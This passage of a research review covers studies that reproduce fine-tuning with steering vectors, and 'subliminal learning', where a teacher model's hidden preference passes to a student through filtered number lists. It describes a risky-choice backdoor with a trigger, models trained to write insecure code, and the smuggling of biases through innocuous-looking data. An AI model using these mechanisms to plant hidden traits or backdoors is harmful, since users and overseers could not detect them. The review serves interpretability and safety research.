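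## Replacement experiments: how much of a fine-tune a vector can reproduce

Cross-model patching copies a different activation for every token, so researchers have to run the fine-tuned model alongside the base model. In a replacement experiment, they add the same vector to the base model for every prompt and measure what share of the fine-tuning gain it recovers. As with patching scores, 0% means no change from the base model and 100% means a full match with the fine-tuned model. Researchers also measure this share on questions that the fine-tuning data did not cover, because a vector could reproduce the gain on the trained task but miss everything else the model learned.

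The vector can come from the fine-tuned model's activations. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses the simplest method, which averages the difference between the fine-tuned and base models' activations over tokens and prompts, then adds the result to the base model at the same layer. Researchers can also train a vector, either on the fine-tuning data or to imitate the fine-tuned model's outputs. A trained vector usually reproduces more of the fine-tune's effect, but it may have little in common with the change that fine-tuning made.

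A high share can be taken as support for three claims. The weakest is that the vector gives the same score as fine-tuning. A stronger claim is that fine-tuning itself shifts the activations by nearly the same vector on every input. A further claim is that the same later components carry both shifts to the output. The first claim can hold without the second, since the scores could match even if the fine-tuned model's shift varied with the question. The third could fail even if the first two held, for example if fine-tuning added a constant shift at layer 10 that later heads read, while the researcher's vector was added at layer 30 and acted through the output matrix.

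### Out-of-context reasoning from one vector

A model reasons out of context when it uses information from its fine-tuning data to answer questions unlike any in that data. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) studied four cases of this in Gemma 3 12B.

| Task | Fine-tuning data | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Choices between a risky and a safe option, always decided the same way | Describing its own attitude to risk |
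| Functions | Inputs and outputs of a function with a random six-letter name | Describing the function in words and code |
| Locations | Distances and directions from a city with a codename, such as "City 12345" | Naming the city and answering questions about it |
| Risk backdoor | Risky choices if a trigger is in the prompt, safe ones otherwise | Reporting that it has a backdoor |

They trained rank-64 LoRA on the MLPs, either in every layer or on the output matrix of a single MLP. On the first three tasks, LoRA in the best single layer did at least as well on the test as LoRA in all layers. The best layer was 22 for risk, 2 for the function 3x + 2 and 15 for Tokyo.

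To see what the single-layer LoRA had learned, the researchers recorded the vector it added at each of 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. For the three tasks without a backdoor, almost every pair of these vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 in absolute value. The LoRA's rank did not force the vectors to lie along nearly the same line, because a rank-64 update can write in 64 independent directions.

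The measure ignores length and sign. The vectors v, 0.2v and −v all have an absolute cosine of 1 with one another, but a LoRA that added a different one at each of three tokens would not be acting like a fixed vector. So Wang and colleagues describe the LoRA as adding a vector along one direction "conditionally". An earlier interim report on the risk task, published on a research forum, gives somewhat stronger evidence. With a rank-4 LoRA in layer 22 and a passage of about 90 tokens on poetry, the cosines were close to 1 without taking absolute values, except at the first token.

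Wang and colleagues then tested causally whether the shared direction was enough to reproduce the LoRA's effect. They extracted it from the LoRA, either as an average or as the first principal component (the direction of greatest variation), and scaled it to the LoRA's average shift along that direction. On the function 3x + 2, the extracted vectors matched LoRA in some early layers, but their results varied more and they generalised less well overall. Vectors trained from scratch did better, matching or beating the LoRA models on all three non-backdoor tasks.

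These experiments mainly compare a vector with a LoRA in one layer, which changes the model less than most fine-tuning does. On Functions and Locations, LoRA in all layers almost completely failed the test, probably because it overfitted, so there was no successful all-layer fine-tune for the vector to reproduce. The researchers also added the trained vectors only at chosen tokens, which were the codename on Functions and Locations and the last token before the answer on the risk task. This made the intervention depend on the prompt even though the vector was constant. Gemma also normalises an MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, and the researchers added the vector before that step, so the shift that reached the stream was not exactly constant.

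The researchers hypothesize that the base model already represents the concept, such as caution or Tokyo, and that LoRA and the trained vector both move activations towards that representation. The logit lens supports this for risk. The tokens closest to the extracted safety vector included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages, though also the unrelated "clarinet". The tokens closest to the Tokyo vector were meaningless.

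Other evidence fits the hypothesis less well. If the trained vector simply replaced a codename with the real concept, it should resemble the activation for "London" minus the activation for "City 12345". The researchers made this kind of comparison for some functions and found very low similarity. Vectors from different training runs on the same function also had low similarity. In the interim report, the trained safety vector had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the vector averaged from LoRA. These figures don't rule out a shared mechanism, since Cheng and colleagues found that refusal vectors with equally low similarity used nearly the same circuit. But nobody has traced the circuits for these tasks, so the experiments test only the first two claims, and the third remains a hypothesis.

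### A conditional behaviour from a constant vector

For the backdoor, a trained vector added at the last token of every prompt reached almost 100% accuracy on new examples of the trained kind, with and without the trigger. This is surprising because the vector is fixed, while the model has to choose the risky option only when the trigger is present.

Attention can make a vector's effect depend on a trigger, because a vector that shifts a head's query can redirect the head to tokens with matching keys. Suppose only the trigger has a matching key, in a ten-token prompt where all the attention scores start equal. The head initially gives the trigger 10% of its attention. If the vector raises the trigger's score by 4, the trigger's share rises to 86%, and the head copies much more of the information its OV circuit reads from the trigger. Without the trigger, no key matches and the attention doesn't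 change. If the copied information promotes risky choices, the vector produces them only when the trigger is present.

Wang and colleagues tested part of this explanation by using activation patching to replace the last token's queries in the steered model with those from the base model. When they did this in every layer, the trigger stopped working, so the vector's effect on queries is necessary for the backdoor. They call this evidence preliminary. They did not identify the attention heads involved, check that the trigger's value vectors push the model towards risk, or run the same patch on the LoRA model. The refusal vectors that Cheng and colleagues traced hardly needed changes in attention patterns, which shows that how a vector works can depend heavily on the behaviour.

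The behaviour was also easier to learn because the model was trained to be safe whenever the trigger was absent. In the interim report, accuracy was much worse when the model was instead trained to behave normally without the trigger. Neither LoRA nor the vector passed the out-of-context test, and both did worse than the original model at reporting the backdoor. This task therefore can't show whether a vector falls short of a fine-tune that does generalise.

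### Self-reports of learned behaviour

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, extended the test to other self-reports. They call a model behaviourally self-aware if it can describe a behaviour it has learned even though its training included no such descriptions. They trained Gemma 2 9B to make risky economic choices, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B to write insecure code, and Gemma 2 27B to play a game where it had to get a person to say "ring" or "spring" without saying the word. They then asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?"

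Their smallest fine-tune was a rank-one LoRA on the output matrix of one MLP. They extracted one vector from it, using the first principal component of its shifts at 20 tokens, and trained another on the fine-tuning examples. The table shows the share of answers that correctly described the learned behaviour.

| Intervention | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
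| LoRA in all layers | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Rank-one LoRA in one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| Extracted vector | 100% | 76% | 64% | 53% |
| Trained vector | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

The vectors came close to the rank-one LoRA on every task, which supports the first claim. The table doesn't include the original models' rates, so we can't compute what share of the gain the vectors reproduced. The experiment doesn't really test the second claim, because a rank-one LoRA on this matrix can only add a single direction, whatever the model has learned.

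A vector may also pass these tests without giving the model any knowledge of itself. Some questions ask for a single word, such as "risk" or "safety", and a vector that made risk-related words more likely everywhere would produce the right answer. Two findings in the interim report offer some support for this explanation. Rewriting ten self-report questions to remove the word "you" barely changed the results, and the safety vector worked at roughly the same layers for self-reports as for ordinary choices between options. This evidence is weak because each set had only ten questions, but it shows no sign of a separate mechanism for self-reports.

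Bozoukov and colleagues also did not find a general self-report direction. They trained separate copies of the Qwen model on risky choices and insecure code, and vectors of the same kind from the two domains had cosine similarities between −0.01 and 0.02. When they used one domain's vectors in the other, only 10 to 22% of answers described the target behaviour. When they removed the insecure-code directions from the risk vectors, at least 92% of answers still described risky behaviour.

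### How constant is the shift from fine-tuning?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, tested the second claim much more widely, on 18 language models from seven families. They trained rank-8 LoRA in every layer on 17 knowledge and reasoning tasks and nine behaviours, and split what it added at each matrix into two parts:

ΔW z = ΔW μ + ΔW (z − μ)

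where z is the matrix's input at the last token of the prompt and μ is the average of z over prompts. The first term is the same for every prompt, and the second varies.

The total activation difference in the residual stream was mostly constant too. On the 17 tasks, its average cosine similarity with the shared shift was 0.91, and the shared part made up 83% of its squared length. For the behaviours, the figures were 0.84 and 71%. On the tasks, full fine-tuning gave almost the same values as LoRA.

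However, the shifts produced by a LoRA with random weights also had a cosine of 0.84 with their own shared shift on the tasks, and 0.66 on the behaviours. Activations tend to have a large average, which any weight change turns into a large constant shift. Suppose the average has length 3 and each prompt's activation typically lies a distance of 1 from it. A random matrix stretches the average and the deviation from it by about the same factor, so about 9/(9 + 1) = 90% of the shift's squared length is constant. Similar shifts across prompts are therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning has found a general concept. This also applies to the cosines Wang and colleagues report, since they did not measure a random LoRA.

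When Gröger and colleagues kept only the constant part of LoRA's effect at every adapted matrix, the models retained 85% of LoRA's gain on the tasks. Removing that part still left 61% of the gain, and two other ways of removing it left 75% and 84%. The constant part is therefore usually sufficient for most of the gain on these tasks, but it is not necessary, because the rest can also produce most of it, as with backup components in patching. The constant part mattered more for traits such as answering in a given language, where removing it left only 33% of the gain.

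These constants are not quite steering vectors, because the researchers added them at individual matrices, and a constant inside an attention layer or MLP can still cause a shift in the residual stream that depends on the input. For a closer comparison, they trained one vector per layer from scratch and added it after the whole block. These vectors averaged 74.6% accuracy across all models and tasks, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the base models. Full fine-tuning reached only 71.8% under the same training protocol, which may have suited it poorly. The trained vectors had a cosine of 0.64 with LoRA's shared shift on the tasks, compared with 0.06 for random LoRAs. Two separate training processes therefore produced partly the same direction, but this correlation doesn't show which components respond to it.

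Gröger and colleagues conclude that the base model already has most of the abilities that fine-tuning appears to add. Their best evidence comes from earlier checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA could make the model write in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, but a set of trained vectors could do this for only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the vectors did as well as LoRA. We would expect this if LoRA can build a new ability but the vectors can only activate one the model already has.

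But a vector's success doesn't prove that the model already had the ability. Two of the nine behaviours required arbitrary rules, a letter cipher and a lookup table, that no model could have learned in pretraining. On these two, keeping only the constant part of LoRA retained 74% of the gain, the lowest figure for any group, but vectors trained from scratch did as well as LoRA. One vector per layer adds up to tens of thousands of numbers, enough to store a small table that the base model can use.

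#### When the extracted vector falls short

Extracting a vector can fail where direct training succeeds. Kunda and colleagues derived vectors from LoRA updates by calculating how each activation begins to change as the update is switched on, then averaging over prompts. They trained three small models to use elaborate analogies, bullet points or archaic language, and tested the behaviours alone and in combination. The vectors, added at one layer, produced the requested behaviour 43% of the time on average, compared with 78% for the LoRA updates, which were added together and applied in all layers.

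The gap was widest for analogies, where the vectors reached 20% and the LoRA updates 74%. In Gemma, the analogy vector almost never worked. For bullet points, the vectors reached 64% and the LoRA updates 94%. Analogies may need a shift that depends more on the question, but the difference could also come from using one layer instead of all of them, or from a linear approximation to a large change. The experiment did not separate these causes. The vectors still did better than ordinary difference-in-means vectors from contrasting examples, which averaged 27%.

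### Reinforcement learning in image and video models

The most detailed replacement experiments come from *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, which studies models that generate images and video, not text. A diffusion transformer turns random noise into an image over many steps. At each step it predicts a velocity, which determines how the noisy image changes. The researchers took eight public models that others had improved by reinforcement learning and tried to reproduce each improvement in the original model with fixed vectors.

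The researchers added vectors to the outputs of the blocks. The vectors could differ between early and late steps, between text and image tokens, and between the passes with and without the prompt, but they didn't depend on the prompt's content. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the vectors had 0.29 million parameters in total, against 18.8 million in the LoRA trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers first averaged the activation differences, then trained the vectors to match the tuned model's velocity, without using the reward. As a control, they used the same training on a LoRA of the same size as the vectors. The table gives the share of the reward gain reproduced for five of the eight models.

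| Model and reward | Averaged vectors | Trained vectors | LoRA of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, human preference | 61.0% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, legible text | 21.5% | 94.4% | 97.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, correct composition | 12.2% | 95.9% | 93.4% |
| Wan2.1 (video), human preference | 59.3% | 111.9% | 69.7% |
| Wan2.2 (video), visual reasoning | 60.8% | 89.8% | 82.1% |

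The trained vectors recovered 90 to 96% of the gain on all six image models and exceeded it on Wan2.1. They can exceed it because they imitate the tuned model imperfectly, and the remaining differences can happen to raise the reward. Wan2.1 was also the only model on which the vectors differed detectably from the LoRA of equal size, so the result gives no general reason to prefer vectors.

The vectors reproduce more than the tuned models' average scores. They solved 91% of the composition prompts that the original model failed and the tuned model solved. The tuned model solved 93% of the same prompts when it started from different noise. Reinforcement learning had reduced the preference-tuned model's variety of images for a given prompt to 52% of the original level, and the vectors reduced it by the same amount.

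These experiments give much less support to the second claim. If the tuned model's shift were nearly constant, the averaged vectors should have worked almost as well as the trained ones, but they did not. For legible text, the trained vectors stayed very close to the average in direction, with a cosine of 0.97 in one run initialized from that average. Yet the small component perpendicular to the average, which averaging misses, produced 96% of the trained vectors' gain on its own.

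Vectors trained from zero on the reward by reinforcement learning, with no tuned model to copy, reached 104% of the fine-tuned model's gain for human preference and 105% for legible text. Similarly, in language models, reasoning vectors trained by reinforcement learning often equalled full fine-tuning.

#### Teaching a new subject

Vectors were worse at reproducing supervised training that taught the model something new. The researchers invented six people, generated ten pictures of each, and trained a LoRA for the image model FLUX.1-dev to draw each person. They measured success by how closely the generated faces resembled the training pictures. Vectors trained to imitate these LoRAs recovered 68 to 83% of the gain in resemblance. A LoRA of the same size recovered 81 to 91% and did better than the vectors for every person. With four public LoRAs for other subjects, the vectors recovered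 73 to 95%, but they missed details such as the painted face of a toy cat.

The experiment changed both the training method and whether the model could already do the task, so it cannot show that reinforcement learning only steers a model while supervised training adds knowledge. Reinforcement learning reinforces outputs that the model already produces at least occasionally, so it is poorly suited to teaching an invented face. Supervised training on a familiar style might be as easy to replace with a vector as reinforcement learning was. Gröger and colleagues' supervised results in language models suggest that the novelty of the task matters more than the training method, though their tasks were very different from drawing faces.

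### Testing for the same downstream route

A vector and a fine-tuned model can produce equal scores and similar shifts even if later components process the two interventions differently. Only the diffusion study tested for this difference using both a vector and a fine-tuned model.

| Study | Same score? | Nearly constant shift? | Same downstream components? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Yes, on three of four tasks | One main direction for LoRA in a single layer | No test |
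| Bozoukov and colleagues | Close to rank-one LoRA | Direction fixed by the design | No test |
| Gröger and colleagues | Yes, for trained vectors | Mostly, but also for random LoRAs | No test |
| Kunda and colleagues | No, only partial recovery | No direct test | No test |
| *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* | Nearly, after reinforcement learning | Averages recover 12 to 79% of the gain | Shared route in one image model |

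In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, image tokens and text tokens read from each other through attention. When the image tokens read the original model's text keys and values and nothing else was changed, 21% of the vectors' gain in legible text remained, as did 26% of the gain from reinforcement learning. For human preference, 11% and 25% remained. Resetting what the text tokens read from the image preserved at least 84% of the gain in all four cases. The gains from both the vectors and reinforcement learning therefore depend mainly on what the image tokens read from the text.

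The vectors and the tuned model also responded similarly to a more specific patch, which reset what text tokens receive from other text tokens. For legible text, the vectors kept 94% of their gain and the tuned model kept 90%. For human preference, they kept 44% and 41%. The vectors therefore reproduced the rewards and also the difference in how much each gain depends on information passed between text tokens.

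In the most direct test, the researchers had the image tokens of the model tuned for legible text attend to keys and values from the steered model. The tuned model kept 95% of its gain with the legible-text vectors, but only 44% with the human-preference vectors. Its later computation can evidently use the steered text activations in place of its own. This is causal evidence that steering and fine-tuning share a route, but that route includes every head through which image tokens attend to text, so the two interventions could still use different heads.

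## Teacher-to-student experiments: which interventions pass to a new model

An intervention that changes one model's behaviour can pass to a second model fine-tuned on the first model's text, even if the text has nothing to do with that behaviour. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls, had it write lists of numbers, and fine-tuned a student model on the lists. The student began to name the owl as its favourite animal. This worked only when the teacher and the student came from the same base model.

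In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5 7B Instruct a system prompt about loving cats and asked it to continue number sequences. They discarded answers with any visible link to cats, then trained a rank-8 LoRA on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the cat prompt. Over six runs, the student named the cat as its favourite animal in 67.7% of answers on average, compared with 2.0% for the original model.

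In these experiments, researchers can change the teacher with a prompt, a steering vector or fine-tuning, but they always fine-tune the student on lists of numbers the teacher wrote. If two teachers express the same preference but produce students that differ internally, the lists must carry information about how the researchers changed each teacher. In the brevity example, a steered teacher and a fine-tuned one might write equally short answers, but only one of them might pass its terseness on to its student. The internal form of the intervention would then predict whether the student becomes terse, which the teachers' ordinary answers would not.

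### From a prompt to a vector

Blank and colleagues propose that the teacher's prompt acts mainly like a steering vector and that the student learns a similar vector. They computed one vector for each model:

v_teacher = average of h_base(cat prompt, x) − h_base(neutral prompt, x)

v_student = average of h_student(neutral prompt, x) − h_base(neutral prompt, x)

Here x is a request for numbers and h is the residual stream at a chosen layer. The first vector measures how the cat prompt affects the original model. The second, an activation difference, measures how fine-tuning changed the student.

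One experiment tested whether v_teacher was enough to produce the trait in a student. The original model wrote numbers without the cat prompt while being steered with v_teacher, and a student trained on those numbers named cats far more often than the original model did. When the teacher kept the cat prompt but its activation along v_teacher was removed, the transfer almost disappeared. The vector is therefore a cause of what passes into the data, but it captures only part of the prompt's effect on the numbers. Adding it at the token that opens the model's answer gave 32% of the improvement in predicting the teacher's numbers that restoring the prompt gave.

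During training, the student's average shift became steadily more aligned with v_teacher. In students trained on ordinary numbers, the cosine similarity stayed near 0.1. Because this evidence is correlational, two interventions tested whether v_student causes the preference for cats. Adding v_student to the original model produced the preference without fine-tuning. Replacing the student's activation along v_student with the original model's removed more than half of the preference.

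These tests support a looser claim than one vector acting at one place. In the Qwen model, v_student came from layer 10, but the researchers added it at every layer. They also chose the layers and strengths separately for each test. Blank and colleagues acknowledge that v_student does not reproduce the whole preference and that removing it leaves some of it behind.

The tests were repeated with a teacher fine-tuned, rather than prompted, to prefer cats. Its students were less affected. After nine passes through the data, 19.2% of their answers named cats. Steering with v_student reproduced 58% of the preference, and removing v_student from the student eliminated over 80% of it. A vector can therefore account for much of the transfer from a fine-tuned teacher too, at least for a simple preference.

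The account also predicts which traits should transfer. Across 16 animals, Blank and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 between how well v_teacher steered the original model and how often the student later named the animal. Steering failed completely for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and students did not learn to prefer any of them. Steering worked for peacocks, and the student learned to prefer them after ten passes through the data, though not after two.

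The strength of the teacher's own preference for the animal may explain this correlation. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found a similar correlation in Pythia models with 160 million parameters, but they could no longer detect it after controlling for the strength of this preference. A strong preference may make a teacher both easier to summarise as a vector and a better source of training data.

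### Random vectors and different base models

If students learn whatever vector acts on the teacher, they should also learn vectors that have no recognisable meaning. Blank and colleagues tested this by steering teachers with random vectors and with vectors for traits such as happiness, pirate speech and concise writing. Each teacher wrote 100,000 number sequences. In every case, the student's activations moved in the same direction as the steered model's, and the student predicted the steered text better than the original model did. The student's visible behaviour changed only if the vector also changed behaviour when the researchers added it directly. Blank and colleagues call the general effect steering vector distillation. Subliminal learning is then the special case in which the learned vector has a recognisable meaning.

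A student can therefore inherit an intervention without showing it in its behavior. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result involving a preference for one answer letter in multiple-choice questions. The preference transferred in seven of eight models, by up to about 10 percentage points. In Phi-3-medium, researchers found a clear direction for the preferred letter and could steer with it, but without steering the model did not choose that letter more often.

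The vector account also suggests why transfer usually fails between different base models. A cat vector has some effects that come from its meaning, such as more talk about cats, and others that are specific to one model's weights, such as slightly different digits. Filtering removes the first kind from the data. A student with different weights cannot learn from the second kind, because no cat vector in that student would produce the same digits.

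Blank and colleagues extracted vectors for ten traits from Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 3 7B, then tested whether adding a model's own vector helped it predict numbers from a teacher with the same trait. The vectors helped most reliably when the teacher was the same model, and OLMo's vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. Fully training each model on the other's numbers did not convincingly transfer a preference for cats, dogs or tigers. The cat preference also did not transfer from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to students of four other sizes in the same family, whose preferences changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 points.

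Tang and colleagues show that the teacher and student do not strictly need to share a base model. They used small models without chat training, fine-tuned the teachers, and varied the students' architecture, size, initial weights, training data and the order of that data. They counted how many students preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did.

| Teacher and student (Pythia, unless noted) | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
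|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

In each row, far more students were above the controls than chance would predict, though the gains were usually small when the teacher and student were different models. Shared weights thus make transfer much stronger and more reliable. Transfer between different models suggests that some of the signal doesn't depend on one model's particular weights, and Blank and colleagues' explanation doesn't cover this.

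### Students of steered and prompted teachers

Two teacher models given the same animal preference can affect their students differently. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) compared prompted teachers with steered ones in Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. To make a steering vector for each of 55 animals, they prompted the model with "Tell me about" the animal, recorded the residual stream just before the answer, and subtracted the average over all the animals. They steered at layer 14 in Gemma and layer 21 in Llama. Each teacher supplied 30,000 lists of numbers.

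Both steered and prompted teachers passed on their preferences. The researchers then measured each student's average activation difference on ordinary number lists and compared it with the animal vector, layer by layer. For students of the steered cat teachers, the cosine similarity peaked sharply at the layer where the teacher was steered. For students of the prompted cat teachers, it rose only slightly, just before the output. Under the logit lens, the shifts in students of steered teachers gave "Cats", "Dogs" or "owl", while most of those in students of prompted teachers gave unrelated tokens such as "loneliness" and "infants".

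In a second test, Hadley and Gultepe froze the original model and trained a single vector at the steering layer, using the number lists. The vector produced a stronger preference than LoRA had when the lists came from steered teachers. It produced no reliable preference with lists from prompted teachers, although LoRA had learned one from the same lists. They conclude that the data contain information about the type of intervention and its layer, as well as the favourite animal.

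The evidence for steered teachers is stronger because Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, changed which layers they steered and found that the location of the student's shift changed too. They trained a vector to make a target phrase probable, then added it to the teacher over a range of neighbouring layers. They tried five ranges in each of four models, from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Llama and Phi families. When the range started later in the network, the student's shift best matched the vector at a later layer. Subtracting the vector from the teacher instead generally moved the student in the opposite direction.

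Since the researchers controlled where they steered the teacher, this is causal evidence that the steered layers determine where the student's shift appears. The student's LoRA could change every layer, so the training set-up didn't force the shift to appear at the layers steered in the teacher. The result doesn't show that the shift at those layers causes the student's answers. Testing that would require patching the student.

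Morgulis and Hewitt also recovered the vector's approximate direction from the numbers by training a new vector on the lists, along with its strength and range of layers. They added this vector to the original model and gave the model's responses to GPT-4o, which could often describe the hidden bias. This worked even for phrases such as "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple", which the students rarely wrote. The method assumes that the researcher knows the form of the intervention, and in preliminary tests it failed on data from prompted teachers.

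Hadley and Gultepe also added random noise to the model's weights before making both the teacher and the student from it. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. This supports Blank and colleagues' view that the signal depends largely on accidental features of the weights, because noise should have weakened the link between cats and particular numbers if it came from meaningful associations, such as cats having nine lives. However, the noise could have made the models easier to change for some other reason, and the researchers tried only one way of adding it.

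### Where the data carry the trait

Most numbers in a list carry little information about the teacher that wrote them. Suppose a cat-loving teacher and an owl-loving teacher have both written "412, 533,". If both are almost certain to write 6 as the next digit, that digit cannot distinguish them. But if 6 and 7 are nearly tied, a small shift in activations can make one teacher choose 6 and the other 7. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (ICLR 2026) uses the name "divergence tokens" for tokens where the teachers' choices differ in this way. They are rare, but leaving them out of the training loss mostly removed the transfer. The same treatment in Qwen2.5 7B reduced the answer-letter bias to a quarter of its size, and the remaining bias was within noise.

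Divergence tokens fit well with the vector account. They mark where the signal lies in the data, and the vector account explains what the student learns from it. A steering vector changes the scores a little everywhere, but this alters the chosen token only where two options are close. Training on those choices then pushes the student towards the vector that would explain them.

In some models, the signal doesn't depend on such precise positions. Tang and colleagues kept only the frequency with which a biased Pythia teacher put each number first in its list. They then filled lists from the unbiased model with numbers drawn at those frequencies, regardless of what came before. These lists preserved 40 to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo models. Earlier studies of chat models found that related changes to the data removed most of the effect.

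#### Early layers and the tokens that switch the trait on

The ICLR study also found that the early layers are critical and that fine-tuning one of them is enough for transfer. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, located the effect more precisely by switching LoRA on and off at chosen tokens during generation, in Qwen2.5 7B students whose teachers had been prompted. The training examples all began with Qwen's default system prompt, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud". Most of the preference for cats or eagles remained when LoRA was active only at the "Qwen" tokens, and almost none remained when it was active everywhere else. The important changes were in the MLPs of the first half of the network.

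They then patched activations from a student with the Qwen prompt into the original model, whose prompt called it ChatGPT. Copying the outputs of the early MLPs at any one of many token positions made the original model express the preference, but copying them at the last token before the answer did not. The signal therefore has to be present earlier in the text, so that later attention layers can carry it to the answer.

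This resembles the terse model whose long answers returned when researchers replaced its cache for the text before the question. The learned shift depends on familiar opening tokens, and changing them can hide it. One student named the wolf in 50% of its answers with the Qwen prompt it had seen in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt. A steering vector that a researcher adds at every token does not depend on familiar opening tokens.

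### Whether a prompt reduces to one vector

Blank and colleagues' results appear to conflict with Hadley and Gultepe's over prompted teachers. A fourth group's results are closer to the vector account. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL 8B, a vision-language model, on numbers from prompted teachers. The students represented unrelated pictures as slightly more like their teacher's favourite thing. For each layer, the researchers averaged each student's activation difference over text tokens and added the result to every token in the original model.

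| Study | How the researchers obtained the vector | Where they added it | Result with prompted teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues | Average shift in the teacher or student | One layer or all layers, depending on the test | Reproduced much of the preference |
| Amjith and colleagues | Average shift in the student at each layer | Every token, including image tokens | Gave 211% of the student's shift on pictures |
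| Hadley and Gultepe | Training on the number lists | One layer | No reliable preference |
| Morgulis and Hewitt | Training on the number lists | A learned range of layers | Did not recover the bias in preliminary tests |

The results probably disagree partly because the two papers used different vectors for comparison. Hadley and Gultepe's cat vector came from asking the model to talk about cats, whereas Blank and colleagues' came from the prompt the teacher received. A student could closely copy the prompt's effect and still have little in common with Hadley and Gultepe's vector. This would explain why the cosine similarity had no peak, but not why training a vector on the data failed, since that procedure used no comparison vector.

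The table also suggests a reason for that failure. The vectors that worked came from averaging activations, and the ones that failed came from training on numbers. Training optimizes the vector to predict the numbers, and the best vector for that need not be the one that carries the preference. The prompt changes activations in every layer, and v_teacher accounted for only about a third of the possible improvement in predicting the numbers. A vector confined to one layer might reduce the loss without learning the trait, while LoRA can change many layers at once and might learn the trait along with everything else.

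Token position may also matter. Hadley and Gultepe averaged the student's shift over the numbers in the answers, while Blank and colleagues measured it on the prompt or at the start of the answer. If the preference depends on opening tokens, as Nief and colleagues found in Qwen, averaging over the answers could miss much of it. The difference in models is a weaker explanation, because Blank and colleagues also found that a vector carried a preference for tigers in Llama 3.1 8B. In that experiment, however, the teacher rewrote ordinary text instead of listing numbers.

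Even the successful vectors simplify what the student learned. In Qwen3-VL, the constant vector overshot, with a shift of 211%. The researchers attribute this partly to the student's shift being larger on text than on images, so the student didn't add the same vector to every token. The match was closer for generated pictures. When the model served as the text encoder of an image generator, the vector raised the share of cat pictures by 7.2 points, compared with 5.3 for the students.

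The students also seem to learn the subject of the prompt more reliably than its attitude. After training on numbers from teachers that hated cats, students named the cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, almost as often as students of cat-loving teachers (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). A vector for "cat" would have this effect. But attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65% of answers if the teacher loved it and 3% if the teacher hated it.

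A constant shift explains a large part of the transfer from prompted teachers in the Qwen models, but a prompt is not equivalent to one vector at one layer. The claim that students inherit the type of intervention is well supported for steered teachers. For prompted teachers, the evidence comes from two models, and the layer-by-layer comparison covers only cats. Extracting Blank and colleagues' two vectors from Hadley and Gultepe's models would test this claim directly.

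### Whether transfer needs an adaptive optimiser

The second dispute concerns the optimiser used in training. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies every parameter's gradient by the same learning rate. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam also divide by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. Blank and colleagues found that students learned the preference for cats with Adam but not with plain SGD. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted the learning rates so that both optimisers reached a similar training loss.

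They traced it to a small share of LoRA parameters with very large gradients. In an invented example, parameter A has a gradient of 100 that keeps changing sign, while B has a gradient of 0.1 that always points towards the teacher's vector. With a learning rate of 0.001, SGD moves A back and forth by 0.1 at every step but needs 1,000 steps to move B that far. Adam rescales both gradients to a size of about 1, so B moves by about 1 in the same 1,000 steps, while A's movements stay small and largely cancel.

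An experiment supported this explanation. The researchers froze the 10% of parameters to which Adam gave the smallest step sizes, then trained the rest at a single rate. The student still acquired the trait, so even in their set-up, transfer did not depend on continuously adapting step sizes, as long as a few parameters could not dominate.

Morgulis and Hewitt obtained transfer with plain SGD after searching for a suitable learning rate. On Qwen2.5 7B they used 0.3, which is 1,500 times the 0.0002 they used for Adam. In the other three models the ratio ranged from about 330 to 5,000. Nief and colleagues report that plain SGD did about as well as a version of Adam with prompted teachers. Morgulis and Hewitt's steered teachers gave a stronger signal than prompted ones, which might have made up for a poorer optimiser but can't fully explain why SGD worked. Tang and colleagues also succeeded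 with SGD in Pythia, using fine-tuned teachers and a learning rate several hundred times as high as Adam's.

Adaptive optimisers are therefore not always necessary for transfer, though they make it much easier. It is unclear why SGD failed for Blank and colleagues, who say they could not reproduce Nief and colleagues' result with the same settings. Comparing students at the same training loss does not explain the failure, because two students can predict the numbers equally well after learning different things about them.

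#### Low rank and full fine-tuning

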